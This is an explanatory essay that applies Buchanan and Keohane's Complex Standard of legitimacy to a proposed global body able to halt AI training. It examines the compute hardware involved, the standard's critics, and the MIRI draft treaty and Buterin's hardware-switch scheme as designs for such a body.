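# The Complex Standard of Legitimacy Applied to a Global Authority Able to Halt AI Training

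## What legitimacy means and what it would mean to stop AI training

A halt authority is a global body with the power to stop or cap large AI training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. None exists, though researchers have published designs for one. If such a body ordered every large run in the world to stop, a laboratory might obey because it feared a penalty, because its rivals were stopping too, or because it thought the body was entitled to give the order. Philosophers call that entitlement legitimacy. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for it, the Complex Standard, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. Extending their test to a halt authority requires an account of what the body would stop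 and what claim it would make on those who received its orders.

### The hardware behind a training run

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes a large body of data. Each addition or multiplication this takes is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly 16,000 years to do that many, while a hundred thousand such chips working together would need about two months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

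Developers do this work on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives $34,000 as the 2022 release price of one leading model, Nvidia's H100. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Each draws around 1,000 watts, so a large cluster also needs a big building, cooling and a large power supply. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. To etch the finest circuits, TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

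*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters are detectable, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and a handful of firms control the key steps of production. Data, algorithms and finished models are much easier to copy and pass on. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An order to stop training would therefore have to reach fairly few organisations, most of them under US jurisdiction.

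That makes a halt conceivable, but not leakproof. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, and Huawei produces its own AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Better algorithms also weaken any limit that a treaty sets in FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold each year, according to research cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the MIRI draft), which would restrict some research as well as hardware for this reason.

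### Stopping training is not switching models off

People could keep using existing models under a halt on training. The MIRI draft allows this but forbids new training above a set amount of compute. It is aimed at superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would be substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Telling training apart from running models takes some work in practice, because the same chips do both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to running models for its users. A halt authority therefore could not simply close the data centres. It would have to work out what the chips inside were doing. One clue, which Sastry and colleagues mention, is that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically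 reads data stored on site.

Switching off finished models would be much harder than halting training. A trained model is a file that its owner can publish or a thief can steal, and one copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect regulators to have great difficulty finding every copy, and Scher and colleagues warn that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training. They conclude that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run, or that could do much of the work of AI research, because a limit on training alone would no longer contain the danger.

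The distinction between training and running models also affects how much a halt authority has to justify. An order against training applies to a few companies and governments, and it deprives everyone else of a model that nobody has used yet. An order against running models would take a working tool away from the people who rely on it, and enforcing it could mean monitoring their computers.

### The right to rule

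Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule, where ruling means making rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. People also use the word for the widespread belief that an institution has this right, which is less confusingly called "perceived legitimacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Max Weber built his sociology of authority on such beliefs. The public might mistakenly believe a halt authority was legitimate while its inspectors were secretly passing laboratories' secrets to one member state. A scrupulous authority might also be unpopular. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, since Buchanan and Keohane think that global institutions will thrive only if democratic publics regard them as legitimate.

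A treaty to halt AI training that was ratified by 190 states would be lawful, but it would leave open whether the body it created had any right to give orders. Buchanan and Keohane reject what they call the International Legal Pedigree View, which holds that an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent, following the recognised procedures of international law. They reject it because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights, and such governments cannot pass on legitimacy they lack.

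Justice is more demanding than legitimacy, so an institution can fall short of full justice and still have the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons why legitimacy should not require full justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires for it to be a basis for common support. Even if they agreed, progress towards justice needs working institutions, so refusing to support any that are less than just would be self-defeating. A freeze on training would preserve the lead of the countries and companies that already have the best models, and a government without such models could reasonably call that unfair. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, that government could campaign for better terms and still accept that the body had the right to order the freeze. But an extremely unjust institution cannot be legitimate by their standard.

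Legitimacy also differs from self-interest. Once a country has settled which side of the road to drive on, nearly everyone gains by keeping to it, and Buchanan and Keohane say that this raises no question of legitimacy. Nobody has a moral stake in which side is chosen, but people would have moral stakes in almost every feature of a halt to AI training, including who sets the limit and who bears the burden. A company that was behind in the race might welcome the order for commercial reasons alone, and its gain would have no bearing on whether the body had the right to issue it.

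### Obeying an order one thinks mistaken

Suppose a laboratory is halfway through a large training run, and its engineers have tested the model and believe it is safe. The halt authority orders all runs above its limit to stop, and the laboratory stops because the authority said so. It is acting on a content-independent reason, which Buchanan and Keohane define as a reason to comply with a rule regardless of any positive assessment of what the rule says.

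*In Defense of Content-Independence*, by the philosopher N. P. Adams, offers a way to check for such a reason by varying the order and its source separately. If the authority had instead told the laboratory to admit inspectors, the laboratory would have had a reason of the same kind and weight to comply. If a rival company had sent the same instruction to stop, the laboratory would have had no such reason. The reason and its weight therefore come from the source of the order, while the content determines only what the laboratory has a reason to do.

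A halt would depend heavily on reasons of this sort, because people dispute how dangerous any particular run is. Scher and colleagues say that the field lacks reliable methods for predicting when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. If each laboratory obeyed only once persuaded that its own run was dangerous, the order would be no more than advice. The most confident laboratories would carry on, though confidence is poor evidence of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) quotes Friedman's general point that if we can recognise an authoritative statement only by judging whether its contents deserve acceptance, we can no longer tell authority from rational persuasion.

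Philosophical anarchists, as Adams reports, cannot see how an autonomous moral agent could be justified in setting aside the character of an action and relying on someone else's fallible will. This worry applies to a halt authority because the engineers it overrules may be right about their model, in which case a useful system goes unbuilt. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered what is probably the best answer, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A laboratory already has reason not to endanger others, but it judges its own product under commercial pressure and cannot see its competitors' test results. A halt authority with access to many laboratories might judge better, and so meet Raz's condition,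 but only if it had competent staff and good information.

Buchanan and Keohane also require less of global institutions than philosophers usually require of states. Theories of the state tend to assume that a legitimate state may justifiably use force and that its subjects are morally obliged to obey every rule. For global institutions, Buchanan and Keohane require only moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere when others comply, and stronger reasons can override these. The reason not to interfere also applies to parties that have received no order. A cloud company, for example, would have reason not to rent chips to a laboratory trying to evade an order to stop training.

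### Agreeing on one institution

Governments might all want a halt and still fail to get one. Global institutions help states coordinate, but Buchanan and Keohane point out that states must first agree on a particular institution, and they will rank the candidates differently. One government may want a halt because it fears human extinction, another because it fears mass unemployment or a rival's monopoly on the technology. Each will favour its own limit, voting rule and end date. If each supports only the institution it considers morally best, none will get enough support to work.

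The social function of legitimacy judgments is to let parties who disagree about justice support the same institution for moral reasons that each can accept from its own standpoint, provided that none of them insists on an ideally just one. Buchanan and Keohane claim that such support has two advantages over support based on self-interest alone. The first is that people do care whether an arrangement shares its burdens fairly. The second is that moral commitment can last when interests shift or threats stop being credible.

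Most global institutions can survive a few non-members, but one large defector could defeat a halt on AI training. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would fail in the same way, probably within a couple of years, as the next contender caught up. Even if ten actors capable of a forbidden run each independently had a 95% chance of abstaining, the chance that all ten abstained would be about 60%.

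Self-interest is also a weak support for a halt when the halt most needs one, because the more completely other governments stop, the bigger the lead for any that continues. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens won't want that lead, but one that doubts the danger will.

The MIRI draft relies on inspections and sanctions, and a sceptic could reply that these would keep such a government in line whatever it thought about anyone's right to rule. But other governments have to keep choosing to impose sanctions, which hurt them too, and the defector may say that the body never had the right to give the order. Moral reasons alone seem unlikely to restrain a determined great power, but they could matter more to whether the other governments stay united against it.

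People can also withdraw support based on the same judgments. If they believe an institution falls below the standard, Buchanan and Keohane expect that coordination may break down until the institution reforms or a better one replaces it. A trade body might survive several years of such a breakdown, but a halt authority would have far less time, because a developer with a hundred thousand chips could finish a large training run in a couple of months.

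## How the Complex Standard works

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority*, theories of legitimacy for international bodies tend to fall between two extremes. One is that an institution gets its right to rule from the consent of states, and the other is that it must be democratic, as a legitimate state must be. Buchanan and Keohane reject both, along with a compromise that counts only the consent of democracies, and they base the Complex Standard partly on what they find missing in all three.

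### Three standards that fail

Even if many governments have no legitimacy to pass on, a defender of state consent can still argue that every state's consent should be necessary because this stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this would give tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions, and generally have more to fear from a powerful state acting outside such an institution than from one dominating it from within.

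Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, considers this argument too hasty. Some global institutions give weak states unequal representation or none, and it is disputed whether weak states do better inside them. A consent rule also restrains strong states, because it bars them from treating a body as entitled to override a state that never agreed to it. This is a reason to value wide consent, even from undemocratic governments, but it does not show that each of them should have a veto. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a refusal by China could make a halt authority useless without making it illegitimate.

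Counting only the consent of democratic states excludes tyrants but leaves three problems. First, consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and a weak democracy has little choice but to join a body such as the WTO. Second, voters have only nominal control over international officials, because they elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate, who helps to supervise a bureaucracy. Third, democracies answer to their own citizens, although their decisions also affect people elsewhere. Buchanan and Keohane warn that because democracies tend to be richer than other states, an institution answerable only to them could work against the world's worst-off people.

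Buchanan and Keohane argue that the conditions for what they call the Global Democracy View do not exist. On this view, an institution is legitimate if and only if everyone in the world has an equal say in how it operates. There is no global political structure that could exercise such democratic control, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. Nor is there a worldwide public that regularly discusses common problems and agrees which of them to decide together. Elections would not be enough in any case, because a democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials. This argument is mostly about feasibility, so it would weaken if those conditions developed, and Buchanan and Keohane offer their own standard only for the time being.

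### The parts of the standard

From these failures they draw up six requirements, or desiderata, for a better standard:

1. It gives people a public basis for supporting an institution together, using moral reasons they can accept while disagreeing about justice.
2. It demands less than justice but still rules out extreme injustice.
3. It treats the ongoing consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary and never as sufficient.
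4. It promotes the values behind the demand for democracy without requiring a global democracy.
5. It allows for institutions whose goals, as well as methods, change over time.
6. It makes up for weak democratic control over officials and for the tendency of democracies to disregard foreigners.

The Complex Standard responds to this list with three elements: the consent of democratic states, three substantive criteria, and a group of "epistemic virtues". The epistemic virtues concern what outsiders can find out about an institution and whether they can use that information to change it.

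The consent has to come from democracies that do a credible job of respecting their citizens' rights, and it has to continue after the founding. For example, states might periodically reaffirm the treaty. The consent doesn't have to be unanimous. If a democracy is waging an unjust war, its objection to a body that exists to restrain such wars hardly counts against that body. Buchanan and Keohane claim only a strong presumption that an institution without this ongoing consent is illegitimate.

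Minimal moral acceptability, the most basic of the substantive criteria, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights. Buchanan and Keohane understand human rights as protections for basic human interests against the standard threats of the day, so the list can change. For example, people have always had an interest in physical security, but protecting it also requires a right to due process once a state has police and courts. Theorists disagree about the full list, so the criterion covers only the least controversial rights: physical security, liberty (at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations) and subsistence. An institution that keeps violating these rights fails the criterion, but one that merely does little to promote them need not. Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assign an institution a duty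 just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting.

Comparative benefit means that the institution provides benefits people could not otherwise obtain. It is compared both with other possible institutions and with having no institution. An institution's legitimacy is in question if an alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, would not be too burdensome to switch to, and is itself minimally morally acceptable. The word "significantly" allows for some inefficiency. But if officials keep refusing to make obvious improvements, that is evidence that they are grossly incompetent or not serious about the institution's purpose. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN Human Rights Commission, whose members included notorious human rights abusers and which Libya chaired in 2003.

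An institution lacks integrity if its performance shows a pattern of egregious departures from its own procedures or major goals, or if those procedures predictably undermine the goals. The Security Council now acknowledges stopping large-scale violations of human rights as one of its chief aims, so it would lack integrity if its way of making decisions left it unable to do so. Integrity overlaps with comparative benefit, which measures an institution's current performance, but integrity also gives people grounds to trust that the institution's officials will go on delivering if the goals change.

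The epistemic virtues start from accountability, which has three ingredients: standards that officials must meet, information that lets others judge whether they meet them, and sanctions for failure. Most global institutions already have some accountability. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. Buchanan and Keohane therefore focus on the terms of accountability: which standards an institution must meet, who may hold it to them, and whose interests those judges represent. People reasonably dispute these terms, so a legitimate institution must let them contest and revise those terms.

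Narrow transparency means that those already entitled to judge the institution can get information they can understand and use, without unreasonable expense or effort. Publishing documents does not guarantee this. Broad transparency extends the same access to people who dispute the institution's goals or its terms of accountability. It includes a duty of public justification, under which officials must give reasons for their more controversial and consequential policies and help critics respond in time. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedures of domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it.

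Buchanan and Keohane rely on outside critics to check the institution. These are independent people and organisations that gather, verify and interpret information about it. Some specialise in finding facts and others in piecing them together. Officials cannot predict when scattered facts will add up to something damaging, which gives them a reason to behave well. Legitimacy therefore depends partly on an institution's surroundings. Two bodies with identical rules could differ in legitimacy if active campaigners and experts scrutinised only one of them.

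### How the criteria combine

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three substantive criteria as presumptive requirements. An institution that fails one is presumed illegitimate, but other facts may rebut that presumption in extraordinary circumstances. Whether they do depends largely on what is at stake. An institution without integrity might still be legitimate if it gave important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives were worse. But success in gradually freeing trade would not excuse an institution that abused human rights.

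Buchanan and Keohane also call the criteria "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. An institution's claim is stronger the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them. This gives only a partial ordering. Suppose we score institutions from 0 to 3 on moral acceptability, benefit and integrity, in that order. An institution with scores of (3, 2, 2) has a stronger claim than one with (2, 2, 1), because it is at least as good on every criterion and better on two. The principle does not rank (3, 1, 2) against (2, 3, 2), because Buchanan and Keohane assign no weights to the criteria. They also set no score at which a strong claim becomes a right to rule. In their examples, basic rights outweigh both integrity and freer trade, but most conflicts between the criteria call for judgement.

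Judging an institution also takes information that insiders have and outsiders often lack. Outsiders may find it hard to establish whether a body is breaking its own rules, but they can much more easily notice when it won't answer questions about them. Buchanan and Keohane therefore use broad transparency as a proxy for the substantive criteria. They draw a comparison with the used-car market, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. A buyer cannot tell by looking whether a car is sound. If the seller refuses to let a competent mechanic examine it, the buyer has good reason to infer that it is unsound, because the seller of a sound car would usually gain from the inspection. Similarly, an institution's persistent refusal to release the information outsiders need to judge it creates, by itself, a presumption that the institution is illegitimate.

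The inference is weaker for an international body, which may have innocent reasons to refuse, than for a used-car seller, who has hardly any. Buchanan and Keohane accept, for example, that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes talks more likely to break down. They still want a very strong presumption in favour of transparency. They argue that deeper public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, but that the public has no democratic remedy for secret decisions by officials it does not control.

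### The World Trade Organization as an example

Buchanan and Keohane discuss the WTO throughout their paper but don't give an overall verdict on it. Taken in order, their remarks show the different role each part of the standard plays.

Many democracies belong to the WTO and have stayed in it, so it avoids the presumption against bodies that lack democracies' consent. But that consent does little to support the WTO's legitimacy, because a state has to join to take part effectively in the world economy. Buchanan and Keohane cite Richard Steinberg's research on the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994. Steinberg found that consent to the new rules was merely nominal, since the alternatives for poor countries were so unattractive.

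"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" cites the WTO's policies on intellectual property in essential medicines as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. To show that the WTO fails on minimal moral acceptability, a critic would have to argue that these policies violate a basic right, such as physical security, and not just that the WTO could do more for the sick. On comparative benefit, the WTO offers freer trade and a system for settling disputes. The critic would have to show that what states could realistically have instead, perhaps a patchwork of regional agreements, would be significantly better and not too costly to reach. Integrity depends on whether the WTO keeps its own promises. If it claims to bring the benefits of trade to all its members but consistently develops policies that exclude the weaker ones, it is less legitimate.

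Suppose the WTO passes all these tests and every member gains, but the rich members gain far more. People will disagree about whether this is unfair and about how unfair an institution can be before it loses the right to rule. The three substantive criteria do not settle either question. Buchanan and Keohane designed the epistemic virtues for such disputes. The WTO would have to release usable information about who gains, justify its policies in public, and let critics from countries with little bargaining power press for different goals. If it did, it could be legitimate while the argument about fairness continued.

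### Does it keep enough of democracy?

Buchanan and Keohane's paper has 942 citations in Scopus, a database of academic citations, and some scholars who cite it think it moves too far from democracy. Held and Maffettone make this criticism sympathetically in *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*. They accept that arrangements designed for states may not suit global institutions, most of which don't claim exclusive jurisdiction, but deny that this rules out democracy as a standard. They distinguish institutional forms, such as majority rule and political parties, from the values of political equality, accountability, public deliberation and self-determination. Other forms can also express these values, so a body without elections can still do so, for example by hearing the people it affects.

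Buchanan and Keohane can agree with nearly all of this, as Held and Maffettone acknowledge. They argue that an institution meeting the Complex Standard serves three democratic values: equal regard for everyone's fundamental interests, principled collective deliberation, and mutual respect between people as beings guided by reasons. These values do not include political equality, in the sense of an equal share of power. Officials might weigh a poor farmer's interests carefully without giving the farmer any say in the outcome.

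For Held and Maffettone, the moral equality of persons creates a presumption in favour of political equality, and anyone who denies the connection has to justify that denial. The argument that global democracy is infeasible justifies forgoing a worldwide vote, but not forgoing smaller steps, such as reserving seats on a governing board for regions that would otherwise have none.

### Conflict that information cannot settle

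Buchanan and Keohane hope that good information and open deliberation will narrow disputes about what global institutions ought to do. Karlsson Schaffer thinks that they mistake political conflict for a lack of knowledge. People who dispute the list of human rights already know what they think, and they have no evident reason to defer to a small group of philosophers who agree with one another. Comparative benefit has the same problem, because Buchanan and Keohane do not settle whose benefit counts when interests conflict. An institution to prevent irregular migration might benefit governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants. A different arrangement might benefit the migrants and harm those governments, and measuring efficiency would not be enough to choose between the two.

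In their defence, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish moral disagreement from moral uncertainty, and they ask only for deliberation directed toward "resolving or at least reducing" them. But the migration case exposes a gap. A halt on AI training would raise the same difficulty, since it would protect people from a danger they rate very differently and delay a technology that some expect to bring cures and others unemployment. Anyone applying comparative benefit to a halt must first decide whose benefits count. Buchanan and Keohane would naturally start from equal regard for everyone's fundamental interests, but that does not settle how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely gain.

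Karlsson Schaffer also objects that accountability ultimately means punishment, and that deliberation about its terms has to end with someone making a decision. Buchanan and Keohane already partly answer the point about punishment, because they include sanctions in their definition of accountability and expect national legislatures to apply them while civil society does the monitoring. But they do not specify who finally decides a dispute over the terms of accountability, so an institution could consult its critics for years without changing anything.

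A related objection is that if weak states have no real choice about joining, and voters barely control their delegates, it is unclear why the consent of democracies should be even a necessary condition for legitimacy. A good answer is that pressure to join makes a state's refusal more informative, even though it makes acceptance less so. If most democracies stayed out of the WTO despite the disadvantages of doing so, that would be strong evidence against its legitimacy. This answer does not help with Karlsson Schaffer's further question of how to weigh consent, including whether India and Iceland should count the same and what follows when democracies disagree.

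Karlsson Schaffer would keep the criteria as a list of values for people to balance case by case. Counting principles already work much like this, except that Buchanan and Keohane also specify where the burden of proof lies.

### More power, more to justify

The International Telecommunication Union mostly coordinates technical matters, while the UN Security Council can authorise force. Buchanan and Keohane judge both by the same criteria. In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz considers these criteria too minimal for powerful institutions. Rules affect people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own lives and their share in making the rules they live under. The more an institution can affect autonomy, the more it should have to do to earn the right to rule.

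Scherz measures an institution's power by the range of issues it covers, how much those issues matter to people's lives, whether its rules bind directly or only once states implement them, and what effects they have in practice. Institutions at the minimum on all four have low power. Those whose rules bind directly, and which rank high in at least one other respect, have high power. The requirements build up from one level to the next:

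| Level of power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Respect them | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Take active care that the institution's rules do not undermine them | A procedure for contesting rules and actions | Consultation of those affected |
| High | Protect them against violations by others | Representation through democratic states | Rights to take part, for individuals and states |

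All institutions also need comparative benefit and broad transparency.

A halt authority would probably rank high on this scale because its effects could be very large, even though it would cover a narrow range of issues. Scherz also treats rules as directly binding in practice if states are politically or economically compelled to implement them, as they might be under threat of sanctions. If it ranked high, the authority would need democratic representation, which Scherz thinks a voluntary association of democratic states could best provide. A halt would be unlikely to last without China, however, and Scherz leaves open what standards apply to a high-power institution with both democratic and undemocratic members.

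Buchanan and Keohane could reply that they never meant the standard to stay minimal. They expect institutions to meet higher standards as the scope of human rights becomes clearer, and they recognise that some institutions have a larger role than others in securing those rights. Buchanan later went further, adopting what Scherz calls the "metacoordination view", on which the criteria for legitimacy vary with the risks and benefits of giving an institution power. Scherz objects that this view does not specify which risks and benefits matter, and proposes autonomy as the answer. Someone who accepts the Complex Standard could add the graded requirements to it.

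Institutions also differ in what they do. Erman (2018), in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argues that principles of legitimacy may depend on an institution's function, such as making laws, making or implementing policy, or monitoring, and develops five principles that vary with function. *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity* presents purpose, competences and procedures as the three things to examine in judging the Council.

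A defender of the Complex Standard could reply that its criteria are general enough to take on different content for different institutions. For a monitoring body, integrity might mean accurate and even-handed reports, and for a rule-making body it might mean following its own voting procedures. Erman's approach would still be useful in judging a halt authority, which would set a limit, inspect data centres and order training runs to stop, because a single judgement on the whole body could overlook an abusive inspectorate if the council were well run.

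*Legitimacy as the right to function* (Hilbrich 2021) proposes a broader concept of legitimacy because many global institutions neither coerce anyone nor create moral obligations. This matters less for a halt authority, because a body that orders laboratories to stop is claiming a right to rule in the ordinary sense.

### Where legitimacy begins

Counting how many principles each institution satisfies can show that one has a stronger claim to legitimacy than another, without showing whether either is legitimate. In *Just International Normative Structure*, Choe (2012) considers this a serious defect because the account gives no clear standard for deciding whether an institution is legitimate. Choe also suspects that comparative benefit and integrity belong to an account of good governance rather than legitimacy. Choe further objects that the account doesn't require fair dealing or impartial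 review and has no specific enforcement mechanism. In Choe's alternative, legitimacy depends on substantial compliance with a structure of international rules founded on due process and formal equality.

Enforcement is a lot to expect of a standard meant to help people decide when to support an institution. Buchanan and Keohane do describe a source of pressure on officials, who know that outsiders who cannot get information may conclude that the institution is illegitimate and withdraw their support. They can answer the objection about good governance by saying that people have little reason to treat an institution's orders as binding if it delivers no benefits or ignores its own rules. The lack of impartial review is harder to defend. Officials must give reasons publicly and face criticism, but a laboratory that thought an order against it was mistaken would want an independent tribunal,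 which the Complex Standard does not explicitly require.

The missing threshold also matters in practice, because the laboratory has to decide whether to stop training. In *Governance and Legitimacy*, a lecture on places where the state is weak, Keohane (2007) set a firmer threshold, under which an institution is illegitimate if it fails on either minimal moral acceptability or comparative benefit. Integrity is a matter of degree, and so is a fourth criterion, epistemic quality. To meet this fourth criterion, an institution must at least report fairly accurately on its activities and not rest on palpably false beliefs, as racist institutions do. Keohane also gives weight to the direction of change, so an inferior institution that can improve might be more legitimate in the long run than a better one that can't.

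The lecture's four criteria omit the consent of democratic states, presumably because Keohane was adapting the standard to situations without genuine democratic publics. Keohane took sole responsibility for the changes, so they are not evidence that Buchanan had come to agree with them. Buchanan later took a relaxed view of comparative benefit. Scherz quotes a 2013 passage in which he denies that a legitimate institution must do better than every feasible alternative.

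The 2006 paper and the lecture can disagree about whether an institution is legitimate when it persistently violates a basic right but prevents a disaster that nothing else could. Under the paper, it could still be legitimate if it has the resources and the will to correct the violation, but the lecture makes no such allowance. Supporters of a halt authority might well claim that the authority is in that position.

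## Two designs for a body that could stop AI training

The strength of that claim would depend on the authority's design, and the two published designs differ sharply. The MIRI draft is a fifteen-article treaty that would create an organisation with a governing council, a technical staff and inspectors. The signature scheme comes from *d/acc* (2025), a blog post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The scheme is mainly a mechanism inside AI hardware, and Buterin says very little about the bodies that would control it.

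### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The draft gives power to two organs. The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and others may join later. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, checking how they are used and gathering information from member states. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person at any time.

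The Council acts only by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other governments that join the treaty take on all its obligations but get no vote on the Council. The Council may choose some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, representatives of every signatory would also work in the division that controls research.

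Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that the rules can adapt faster when fewer governments are needed to change them. They leave the question of seats for other states to negotiation. They also write that the Council emulates the governing board of the nuclear non-proliferation system, but that board, which belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, has 35 members.

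The technical body can revise most definitions and limits, subject to the veto. The Director-General can make urgent changes, which lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. More fundamental changes require an amendment, which every Council member must accept. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

### The limits on training and hardware

The draft sorts training runs by the amount of compute they use:

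| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, possible monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The technical body may grant exceptions for activities the Director-General considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Some of these activities could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

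The ban is strict by current standards. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times the limit. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, according to MIRI's summary. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but because that is hard to predict, they limit compute instead and leave a wide margin.

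Better algorithms would shrink that margin. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After two years, it would match a model that took nine times the legal limit to train when the treaty began. The technical body could lower the limit to compensate.

The lower limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but Scher and colleagues think it could stop anyone from substantially improving them.

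The treaty would back up its limits on training with a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's summary compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find all larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

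Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident. At the same speed, a secret run on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. To stop owners from getting round this by linking several small clusters, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task.

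### One training run, from report to refusal

Suppose France has joined the treaty, and a French company wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half the ban threshold and fifty times the monitoring threshold. The company plans to use a thousand H100s, which would take about six days at full speed. A cluster that large is already in a declared facility.

The French government must report the run to the technical body before training starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body's staff can examine the data at the facility, under supervision and with a log of what they look at. The staff can refuse the run solely because the company holds too much back. They also agree in advance on a set of small changes that the company may make during training.

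Next, an American and a Chinese inspector come to the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. A new training method not on the list would rule out the run, even if the method did not make models more dangerous. Both inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and either may demand changes or refuse.

If the Chinese inspector approves a training run and the American refuses, the run cannot start. The article on training does not list grounds for refusal or require the inspector to give reasons. The French government could open a dispute, but the draft allows the Executive Council to arbitrate. Since the Council works by consensus, the United States could presumably block a ruling against its own inspector.

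If the company went ahead anyway, the French government would have to stop the run and report it. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains without authorisation and in breach of its limits is trying to create superintelligence, even if they only want a better chatbot. This matters because other members may respond to evidence of such an attempt with sanctions or, as a last resort, with force.

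If both inspectors had approved, the technical body could have monitored the training and asked for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). If these showed worrying abilities, it could have ordered a pause for this run or for a whole class of runs. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. Read literally, the draft would let the United States or China block a pause of a run already under way, including a run by one of its own companies. Neither could use the veto to lift the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the ban is part of the treaty and does not depend on an order.

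### A switch in the hardware

Buterin is much less comfortable with central control than Scher and colleagues are. "D/acc" stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, the idea that people should speed up technologies that protect them without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin's first choice for regulating AI is therefore liability, under which courts make someone pay for the damage an AI causes. Buterin would place liability mainly on users, but also considers placing it on developers, companies that offer AI as a service, and the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into. Buterin would support the signature scheme only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability rules.

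The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. By this Buterin means a time when AI close to superintelligence starts doing things that risk catastrophic damage. He believes a year of concentrated effort could then be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

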